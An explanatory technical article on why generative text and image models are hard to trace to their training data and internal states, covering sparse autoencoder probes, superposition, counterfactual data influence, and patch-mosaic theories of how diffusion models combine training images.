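# Why generative models are hard to explain from their training data and internal representations, and what autoencoder probes can show

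## How generative models store what they learn, and how autoencoders are used to read it

A generative model is a neural network that learns from a large collection of examples to produce new text, images or other media of the same kind. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use generative models of text, and programs such as Stable Diffusion use generative models of images. These models are hard to explain for two reasons. A trained model contains no record of which examples shaped which outputs, and it computes millions of unlabeled numbers between the prompt and the output. Researchers often study these numbers with autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild their input from a restricted code. What an autoencoder can show depends on how the generative model works.

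### How training turns examples into weights

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and repeats. The multipliers are the network's weights, or parameters, and they start out random. During training a program feeds the network an example, computes a loss (a number for how far the output missed its target) and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, stochastic gradient descent, one step on an example $z$ is

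$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $L$ for the loss and $\eta_t$ for the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises with it.

This formula explains much of why outputs are hard to trace to training examples. The final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all the steps, and the individual steps cannot be recovered from that sum. Each gradient also depends on the weights produced by all earlier examples, so changing one early example changes every later step, though usually by very little.

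The weights can also store far less than the training data contains. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on a family of openly released language models, says the smallest has about 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words and word pieces). For *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured capacity using random data, which contains no patterns, so a model must have stored anything it got right. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this with a lower estimate of about 2 bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li derived from made-up facts.

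If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for the small Gemma model too, its weights can store about 9.4 billion bits (1.2 gigabytes), or one bit for every 210 or so training tokens. This estimate extrapolates from smaller models and random strings, but even if it were ten times too low, the weights would be far too small to hold the training text. The model may have kept some passages whole, which researchers call memorization, but most of what it holds must be patterns that many texts share. When Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger datasets, the models memorized until their capacity was full, then began to generalize and memorized less.

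Google DeepMind trained Gemma-2-2B by distillation. At each position, the model was trained to match the full set of next-token probabilities that a larger model computed for the same text, rather than to predict the single token that actually came next. Part of what it learned therefore came from the larger model's training data, so anyone tracing one of its outputs to training documents has to consider both models' training sets.

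### How a transformer turns a prompt into text

Language models today are mostly transformers, a design that processes all the tokens of a text side by side through a stack of layers. A lookup table first turns each token into a list of numbers, 2,304 of them in Gemma-2-2B. Each of the model's 26 layers then adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, write the computation of layer $\ell$ in two lines, leaving out some rescaling:

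$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between positions. For each token, it assigns weights to the tokens before it and copies over a weighted mixture of their information. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. In the prompt "The capital of France is", attention can carry information about France to the last position, and MLPs can contribute what the model has stored about Paris.

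Both parts add to the running list rather than overwriting it, which is why researchers call it the residual stream. An activation is the list at one layer and one position. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's activation into a probability for each of about 256,000 possible next tokens. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A prompt of 100 tokens produces 2,600 activations, or about six million numbers, before the model generates its first token.

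### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many steps until a picture is left. Doing this on every pixel is slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the process into a smaller space, which is how Stable Diffusion works. Their design has two networks, which they trained one after the other.

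The first component is the compressor, an autoencoder whose encoder turns an image $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers $z$ and whose decoder turns $z$ back into an image. The space of all such grids is the model's latent space. If each side shrinks by a factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. Rombach and colleagues tried factors from 1 to 32. Their training loss favoured rebuilt images that look right and realistic over ones that match pixel by pixel, so the compressor could discard detail that viewers would be unlikely to notice.

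The second network, the denoiser, does the generating. In training, a program takes an image, compresses it to $z$, picks a step $t$ at random and mixes in the amount of noise that belongs to that step. The denoiser sees the noisy grid $z_t$ and must predict the noise $\epsilon$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2 \,\right].$$

Here $y$ is the caption, $\tau$ is a network that turns it into numbers, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction. The caption enters through cross-attention, in which positions in the image draw on words in the text. To make a new picture, the program starts with a grid of pure noise, applies the denoiser repeatedly, and passes the result through the decoder once. Rombach and colleagues reported that diffusion models of the time usually took 25 to 1,000 steps.

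The denoiser has layers and activations, as a transformer does, but it runs many times to make one picture. Each step produces new activations at every layer and grid position. Classifier-free guidance, a common technique for making pictures follow their prompts more closely, doubles the number of activations because the denoiser runs both with and without the prompt. Anyone explaining a picture therefore has to specify which step the explanation concerns, a complication that text models do not have in this form.

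### Two jobs for an autoencoder

The two uses of "autoencoder" so far have little in common beyond the word. A latent diffusion model needs its autoencoder, which compresses images, to produce a picture. Developers train it on images before they train the denoiser. Its code is smaller than its input and was not designed for people to read.

A probe is an autoencoder that a researcher attaches to a finished model. It trains on the model's activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, attached such probes to the residual stream of Flux 1, a large image generator. They found that the probes rebuilt the activations accurately and that the units in the probe's code were easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders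 for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) does something similar for Stable Diffusion-type denoisers. A single image generator can therefore have both kinds of autoencoder, one that it needs to generate images and a probe that researchers use only to study it, and claims about explanation concern the probe.

### Why single numbers are hard to read

In language models, one number in an activation tends to respond to several unrelated things. A researcher can therefore rarely check for "dog" by looking up a single number, which is why probes are needed. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers a possible explanation, called the superposition hypothesis. It proposes that a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, where a direction is a particular mixture of the numbers in the activation.

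"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrates the effect in a small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

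Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is on at strength 1, the activation measures 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the two far ones. The toy network then adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. This removes the far readings, and a slightly negative bias removes the 0.31s as well. But if two features that are not neighbours are both on at strength 1, the reading is 0.62 for the feature between them, which is off, and only 0.19 for each of the two that are on, so the code fails. The pentagon therefore works only if the features are sparse, which makes such coincidences rare.

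A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. An activation of 2,304 numbers could therefore in principle represent far more than 2,304 features, provided that few are active at once.

Superposition is a popular idea, but it is not certain that large models use it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalize from their toy models to real networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Superposition would produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tried to measure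 superposition by estimating how many separate channels a layer would need to carry its features without interference, then dividing by the number of neurons. In toy models, where the answer is known, their measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it. In small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, they found little or no superposition. For real language models, the estimate starts from features that a sparse autoencoder has already found, so it cannot independently support the hypothesis that motivates sparse autoencoders.

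### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes the superposition hypothesis as its blueprint. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the standard version. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and a list of $n$ features, the encoder computes

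$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ detects one feature, and $z$ holds the $n$ resulting strengths. The ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths, plus a constant offset.

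Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets to lower the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. Researchers want a low L0, the number of active features, but this count stays the same when a strength moves slightly, so it gives gradient descent no useful slope to follow. They therefore penalize the sum of strengths instead. This penalty shrinks every strength, including those of features that are plainly present. The SAE could also make the penalty tiny without becoming any sparser, by making all strengths tiny and all directions long. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

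Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty altogether with the TopK variant. It computes all the strengths, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

L0 is now $k$, which the researcher chooses in advance. A later version, BatchTopK, fixes only the average at $k$ across a batch of activations, so a complicated activation can use more than $k$ features and a simple one fewer.

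Nothing in either loss refers to meaning. The SAE returns directions and strengths, and the labels come afterwards, when a person or a language model looks through the inputs that switch a feature on most strongly and proposes what they share. The usual measure of quality, explained variance, does not refer to meaning either:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}.$$

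It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average activation every time.

Explained variance means little without L0, the number of active features. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial when this number approaches the number of dimensions. An SAE with unlimited features could also reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one active feature, by storing a separate feature for each possible activation, but those features would have no structure worth studying. An SAE can therefore score well on both measures and still have a useless set of features, and experiments with random controls have since found real cases close to this.

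To test whether the part of an activation missing from the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ was important, researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ inside the model and measure how well the model still predicts text. Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, with an SAE of 16 million features. By one common measure, which compares the resulting damage with that of setting the activation to zero, the SAE preserved 98.2 percent of the model's performance. But zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. By the measure the team preferred, the altered GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

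### In what sense the description is low-dimensional

People sometimes call an SAE's output a low-dimensional summary of a model's state, which is true in one sense and false in another. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, using 500 million tokens of web text and several sparsity levels between 80 and 320 active features. As an example, the table gives the numbers for a middle sparsity level.

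| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Numbers in one activation | 2,304 |
| Features in the SAE's list (32 × 2,304) | 73,728 |
| Features active on one activation, on average | 160 |
| Layers in the model | 26 |
| Layers the SAE covers | 1 |

The list has 32 entries for every number in the activation, so it is not low-dimensional. The SAE has about 340 million weights, about 13 percent as many as the whole model, and it covers only one layer.

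But each description is short, using only about 0.2 percent of the list. It gives the index and strength of 160 features, so it takes 320 numbers in place of 2,304. The description of one activation therefore lies in a space of at most 160 dimensions. The next token uses a different selection of features, and so a different small space, and over a long text the descriptions can reach every part of the full space. Older methods such as principal component analysis differ from SAEs in using one small set of directions for every input.

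The SAE's description is also partial. Korznikov and colleagues report an explained variance of about 0.85 for fully trained SAEs, so the description misses some 15 percent of the variation. It also omits the other 25 layers, as well as the attention and MLP computations that produced the state at layer 12 and those that later use it. To follow a computation from prompt to output, a researcher needs probes at many layers and some account of how the features in one layer affect those in the next.

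### What an explanation would have to establish

An explanation of a model's output can point to the training data that produced it or to the model's internal state, including what that state represented and what it did. Good evidence about one does not replace evidence about the other. For example, a researcher might identify the feature behind a phrase without knowing which training documents the model learned it from.

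For training data, the standard that most researchers accept is counterfactual: how much would the output have changed if the data had been absent? Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, give a formal definition. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $S$ a random subset of the full training set $D$, and $M(A(S), x')$ a measure of how well the resulting model performs on some text $x'$. The counterfactual influence of a training example $x$ on $x'$ is

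$$\mathrm{infl}(x \Rightarrow x') = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x')\big].$$

The influence of $x$ on $x'$ is the average performance on $x'$ of models trained on $x$, minus the average performance on $x'$ of models trained without $x$. An example's influence on itself measures how much the model has memorized it.

The averages are needed because two training runs differ by chance, and that difference is usually larger than the effect of a single document. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so that for any document roughly 100 models were trained on it and 300 were not. Their measure $M$ was the share of tokens that a model predicted correctly. In one case, a news report in the training data had a near-duplicate in the test data. The report's influence on the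 near-duplicate was 0.378, meaning that models trained on the report predicted 38 percentage points more of the near-duplicate's tokens correctly. Every training document had close to zero influence on a test document picked at random.

That last result is easy to misread, because the score is defined for one example at a time. Suppose a text occurs ten times in the training set and each model is trained on a random quarter of the data. More than nine in ten of the models trained without a given copy would still have been trained on another, so each copy would score close to zero even if the ten together were decisive. A low score can mean that the data did not matter, or that other data could have had the same effect. The difference is important to an author, for example, who wants to know whether a model relied on her books.

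The same definition applies to images. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) compares the image a model produced with the one it would have produced without a given source of data, and treats a large difference as the sign of influence. The source can be a single image or everything by one artist, and *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) examines both. This test differs from searching the training set for a similar image. Resemblance is a fair guide to influence when a model has copied. Otherwise, a picture may resemble a training image it did not depend on, because the model would have learned the same thing from thousands of others.

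Claims about internal states need to pass two tests. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something in the activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. Researchers test prediction by observing whether the feature switches on when the concept appears and stays off when it does not. They test causation by strengthening, weakening or deleting the feature's direction while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected from the feature's label. Shabalin and colleagues intervened in this way when they steered Flux 1's pictures by adding SAE features to its activations. A feature can pass the first test and fail the second, since a model may carry information that it never uses.

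Evidence about training data comes from mathematical theories of how image generators combine their material, estimates of the data's influence calculated without retraining, experiments that add or remove data, and observations of released models by outsiders who cannot retrain them. Evidence about internal states comes from theorems about what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can recover, tests against known answers and on practical tasks, and case studies that follow one computation through many layers. Newer work replaces the list of features with a written description of the activation, using what its developers call a natural language autoencoder.

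## Theory of how image generators combine training material

A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training images, but real models mostly produce new ones. Theorists have used this difference to work out how a model combines its training images, and for small models they can now predict individual outputs.

### Why a perfect denoiser could only copy

A denoiser that predicts the noise in a picture also predicts the clean picture, because subtracting the noise leaves the picture. Write the noisy picture as $x_t = a_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $a_t$ falls from 1 to 0 and $\sigma_t$ rises from 0 to 1 as the noise takes over. For a training set of $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the denoiser with the lowest possible loss has an exact formula. The best guess under squared error is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities,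 and here the only possible answers are the training images:

$$D(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x_t)\, x_i, \qquad w_i(x_t) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_t - a_t x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\!\big(-\lVert x_t - a_t x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\big)}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the noisy picture started out as training image $i$.

Suppose a program generates a picture with this formula. At the start the picture is pure noise, all the weights are about equal, and $D$ returns a blurred average of the whole training set. The program takes a small step towards that average. By chance the picture is now slightly nearer to some training images than to others, and these differences affect the weights more as the noise level falls. If the squared distances to two images differ by 1, the nearer image has 1.6 times the weight of the other when $\sigma_t^2 = 1$, 148 times when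 $\sigma_t^2 = 0.1$, and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times when $\sigma_t^2 = 0.01$. Each step towards the heavier image also shortens the distance to it, which raises its weight further. In the end one training image has all the weight, and the program outputs that image.

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) point out that any originality in a diffusion model's output must come from its failure to reach the minimum of its training loss. The question is why this failure produces sensible pictures rather than nonsense.

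### Patches in place of whole images

Kamb and Ganguli looked for constraints that would prevent a network from matching the ideal denoiser. They took two from convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image. Locality means that the output at a pixel depends only on a patch of the input around that pixel. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They then solved for the best denoiser that obeys these constraints.

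Equivariance alone changes little, since the resulting denoiser could only produce shifted copies of training images. Locality has a much larger effect. The value at pixel $p$ becomes

$$D_p(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^{(p)}\, x_i(p), \qquad w_i^{(p)} \propto \exp\!\big(-\lVert x_t[\Omega_p] - a_t x_i[\Omega_p]\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\big),$$

where $\Omega_p$ is the patch around $p$. This is the ideal formula again, except that every pixel has its own set of weights, which depend only on its own patch. The feedback that drove the whole picture towards one training image now works patch by patch, so distant parts of the picture can settle on different training images. Kamb and Ganguli call this the local score machine. In the version with both constraints, a patch can also come from any position in any training image.

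Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the generation process converges, every pixel of the finished picture equals the central pixel of the training patch most similar to that pixel's surroundings in the picture. Because the patches of neighbouring pixels overlap, the patch matched to one pixel limits which patches can match the pixels next to it. They call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic.

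The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The theorem then reduces to a rule that every pixel must have the majority colour of the patch centred on it. A black stripe one pixel wide breaks this rule because only three of the nine pixels in a patch centred on the stripe are black, but a stripe two pixels wide satisfies it, with six of nine. The rule therefore allows any 32 by 32 picture made of 16 pairs of rows, with each pair either black or white. There are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ such pictures, and the rule allows other patterns too.

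### How well the formula predicts trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two standard kinds of convolutional network, U-Nets and ResNets, on small pictures of digits, clothes, everyday objects and celebrity faces. They ran the formula and a trained network from the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. They fitted only the patch size at each step, which they measured in the trained networks. The patches were large in the early steps and shrank to less than about five pixels across near the end.

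For the best-fitting network on each of the four datasets, the median $r^2$ was 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 means a perfect prediction. The breakdown by architecture ranges from 0.89 to 0.96. These scores are for individual pictures, including ones far from anything in the training set, which makes the theory one of the most complete explanations so far of a generative model's outputs.

The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. Late in image generation, the patches are so small that one part of the picture turns into a leg without any information about how many legs there already are.

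Most modern image generators also use attention, which breaks the assumption of locality by letting distant parts of a picture affect one another directly. Kamb and Ganguli compared the unchanged formula's predictions with 100 pictures from a publicly available U-Net with attention, trained on the everyday objects of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. In the largest group, the network seemed to have formed a recognizable object from the predicted mosaic and smoothed the background around it. Some of the other pictures were as incoherent as the mosaic, and some were coherent but looked little like it. Attention therefore seems to make distant parts of a picture consistent with one another, but no formula yet describes how.

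A denoiser can also generate pictures from patches without a trained network. In *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models*, Qiu, Kutulakos and Lindell (2026) applied the ideal denoiser to the patches of a single photograph. With patches of one size, the new pictures kept the photograph's textures but lost its layout. Generating a coarse version first and adding detail in stages restored the layout. The results were about as good as those of networks that need hours of training on the same photograph.

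### What a mosaic means for tracing an output

Suppose a program cuts each of four training images into a four-by-four grid of 16 patches. If every position in a new picture can take its patch from the same position in any of the four images, there are $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible pictures. If patches can also move to other positions, each position has 64 choices and the number rises to about $8 \times 10^{28}$. Requiring overlapping patches to agree removes most of these, but with thousands of training images the number left is still enormous. Almost none of the possible pictures resembles any one training image as a whole, so a search for the most similar training image will usually return one that contributed only part of the picture, or none of it.

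In the patch formula, though, each pixel of the final image can be traced to a training image, the one that contains its nearest training patch. CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 pixels, so at most 1,024 of the 50,000 training images can supply a pixel of any one output.

A list of these sources would not show which images the output depended on. A patch of blue sky five pixels wide has thousands of nearly identical patches, and if its source were missing, the next nearest patch would supply almost the same colour. The list also covers only the last step, but the layout of the picture formed earlier, when the patches were larger and the formula averaged over many images.

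The formula allows a direct test of how an output depends on particular training images. A researcher can delete an image, or all the images by one artist, from the sum, start again from the same noise and compare the results. If the patch sizes stay fixed, this shows exactly how the formula's output would change, without any retraining. It only approximates how the network's output would change, even where $r^2$ is 0.95, because the effect of deleting one image may be smaller than the 5 percent of variation that the formula misses.

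### When a model stops copying

The patch formula produces thousands of new patterns from one black image and one white image. Kamb and Ganguli acknowledge that a sufficiently flexible network trained on the same two images would copy them. The architecture alone therefore can't determine whether a network copies its training images, and the size of the training set clearly matters too.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained two convolutional U-Nets on separate sets of face photographs with no image in common, then generated images from both networks starting from the same noise. With up to 100 photographs per set, each network produced near-copies of photographs in its own set. With 1,000, the outputs were distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, the two networks produced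 nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled photographs in either set.

A network that had never trained on any of the first 100,000 photographs drew almost the same face as one that had, which is strong evidence that no single photograph among them mattered much to the result. Both training sets were full of photographs of faces, so the experiment does not show that such photographs were dispensable in general. Experiments that remove training data from larger models find a similar dilution of each image's influence, known as attribution decay.

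Training time also affects whether a model copies its training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale faces. They counted an output as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A network with 4 million parameters made good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, however large the training set was. Copying began later, after about 300 steps per training image. At that rate, it would begin at 300,000 steps with 1,000 images and at 3 million steps with 10,000. If training stops after the pictures become good but before copying begins, the network produces good pictures that are not copies.

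The delay grew in proportion to the number of images even when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set in every step, so that each image counted equally often whatever the size of the set. This ruled out the explanation that networks take longer on larger sets because they train on each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues instead attribute the delay to the structure of the ideal denoiser, which has a smooth part that almost any large sample of faces would produce and a jagged part that depends on the individual training images. Networks learn smooth functions first. The researchers also solved a simplified network mathematically, with random fixed weights in its first layer, and found that learning split into a fast stage common to all samples and a slow stage whose length grew with the training set.

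They also describe a third regime, in which the training set is so large that the network cannot represent the jagged part no matter how long it trains. Morris and colleagues found something similar in language models, which memorize until their capacity is full and then begin to generalize.

The largest network in these experiments had 16 million parameters, and commercial image generators have billions. Bonnaire and colleagues also trained the face networks by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Most developers use Adam instead. On artificial data, the two stages also appeared with Adam, but after far fewer steps. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that no existing theory alone can predict when a given model will memorize. Outsiders have extracted near-copies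 of some training images from large released models.

### Where the locality comes from

If convolutional networks can copy whole pictures, their architecture does not force them to be local. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that they learn locality from the images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, so a pixel's neighbours are the best guide to its true value. Their evidence comes from the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that uses only linear arithmetic. For a picture $x_\sigma$ with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it is

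$$\hat{x} = \mu + \Sigma\,(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(x_\sigma - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average training image and $\Sigma$ is the table of covariances between pixels. Nothing in this formula imposes locality, yet on ordinary photographs it relies on nearby pixels just as trained networks do. On aligned faces, where distant pixels are also correlated, both the filter and the networks use distant pixels. Lukoianov and colleagues also edited the pixel statistics of a training set, too slightly for a viewer to notice, and the trained network's pattern of dependence changed accordingly.

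This account also explains an odd result of Kamb and Ganguli's. For the U-Net trained on faces, their formula predicted the outputs better when it tied each patch to its original position than when it let patches move. Eyes and mouths appear in much the same place in every photograph of that dataset, and the U-Net had apparently learned to use position.

The Wiener filter is also a serious rival to the mosaic theory as a predictor. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) compared the predictions of several formulas with the outputs of a larger trained network, using 1,000 starting points on each of three datasets. The table gives $r^2$, which is negative when a formula predicts worse than a constant would.

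| Predictor | Objects (CIFAR-10) | Faces (FFHQ) | Animals (AFHQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| Patch formula, fixed positions | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Patch formula, any position | 0.66 | not tested | not tested |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Best version of their own patch formula | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| A second trained network | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

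The last row shows that two networks of different design produce very similar pictures from the same noise. The pictures therefore depend mostly on the data and the noise, and a good theory should be able to predict them. The patch formulas still fall well short of that, even after Niedoba and colleagues tuned theirs to imitate a trained network and gave it extra images that the network had generated.

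The Wiener row matters most for tracing. The filter contains only the average image and the covariances, not patches or individual source images. In a set of 50,000 images, each image contributes about one part in 50,000 to both. Since the filter predicts the networks' outputs about as well as the mosaics do by this measure, a good fit for the mosaic theory cannot prove that a network combines patches from particular images. The mosaics do capture something the filter misses, since the best patch formula had 17 to 32 percent lower squared error and the filter's pictures had oversaturated colours.

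Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe the learned denoiser as a filter that suppresses noise by keeping only wave-like patterns fitted to the contours of the particular picture. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports further support for this in convolutional U-Nets, but transformers, which many newer image generators use, did not appear to share the tendency. Explanations based on the statistics of photographs are therefore more likely to apply to these newer generators than explanations based on convolution, which may need replacing.

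### New combinations and values outside the training range

The same question arises for concepts such as colour, shape and number. A model trained on red squares and blue circles may or may not be able to draw a blue square. Nobody can test this properly on a commercial model without knowing what its training data contained. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues therefore trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on simple drawings, choosing exactly which values and combinations to include (*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, 2026).

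Models mostly drew unseen combinations correctly when the training set had covered many others. After training on 75 percent of the pairings of colour and shape, they drew every one of the remaining pairings correctly. For colour and number, the share of unseen pairings with the right number of objects rose from 38 percent to 97 percent as coverage rose from 25 to 75 percent. With the total number of training images held fixed, more kinds of pairing helped, while more examples of each pairing gave no consistent gain. The exception was shape and number, where even at 75 percent coverage the models got the shape right only 10 percent of the time. In most of the samples the objects touched, so the scoring program counted them as one.

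The models did much worse on values outside the training range. Models trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels drew unseen sizes within that range correctly 97 percent of the time, and sizes outside it 52 percent of the time. They succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above. Models trained on two to seven objects were correct about half the time when asked for zero, one, eight or nine. Enlarging the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference. Results for rotation depended heavily on the random seed. Of ten training runs that differed only in the seed, four handled every unseen angle and three failed badly near the angle farthest from the training range.

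At almost every out-of-range size, these models came closer to the target than they would have by copying the nearest training example, so they were not simply doing that. But they could produce the right size only up to a few pixels outside the training range. Models that worked in a compressed latent space, as Stable Diffusion does, did even worse on size, scoring 7 percent, although this rose to 36 percent when Sethi and colleagues split the latent code into 64 pieces for the transformer instead of 16. They also prompted eight existing text-to-image models. None followed the requested sizes, and the best drew the right number of objects 58 percent of the time.

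*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why combining concepts can fail. A common method runs the denoiser once for each concept and adds up the results. This sum would be correct if the pictures had no noise, but it is wrong once noise is added. Suppose two concepts correspond to bell curves with variances of 0.01 and 100, and they are combined with equal weight. The correct combination has a variance of about 0.02, but the common method produces a variance of 1, which is about 50 times too large.

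Newer sampling methods can correct that error, but not the errors of the denoiser itself, which is unreliable wherever it had little training data. A new combination may fall in one of those regions. In such cases, Soiffer and colleagues found that the denoiser's errors often dominated and that the correction could make the pictures worse. They conjecture that in some realistic settings, no change to the sampling procedure can efficiently fix this for a model trained in the ordinary way.

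Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, had more success by starting from an example. Given one picture of an unseen combination, such as a digit in a new colour, their method searches the trained model for typical images that match parts of the picture, then combines them to guide generation. This worked better than using the example alone or the closest category from training. So a model can contain usable parts of a combination without putting them together by itself, though in these tests the method needed a picture of the combination first.

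### How far the theory carries, and whether "collage" is fair

Large latent diffusion models differ from the networks in the mosaic studies in almost every way that matters to the theory. They use attention throughout, follow text prompts and work on a compressed code. If the code is an eighth as wide and as high as the picture, a patch five cells wide covers about 40 by 40 pixels. The patch formula also does not describe how the decoder turns the code into pixels. Qiu and colleagues showed that patch-based generation can work in a latent space, but they used a single source image. Niedoba and colleagues tested on pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels, generally with one subject each. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, a conference abstract with experiments on handwritten digits, describes a narrow transition between the noisy early phase and the later phase in which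 any purely local denoiser must, in principle, fail.

There is some reason to expect part of the theory to apply to systems like Stable Diffusion. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) found that image diffusion models are generally biased toward local information, and *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extended the patch formula to models whose pictures consist of discrete symbols. But nobody has used the theory to predict the individual outputs of such a system from its training set.

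The same puzzle applies to language models. If a passage occurs once in the training data, a language model with the lowest possible training loss would predict the word that followed it with complete certainty, so it would also recite its training data. Language models avoid this most of the time, but a theory of small local patches does little to explain how, because language models generate text without removing noise and depend on attention to link distant words.

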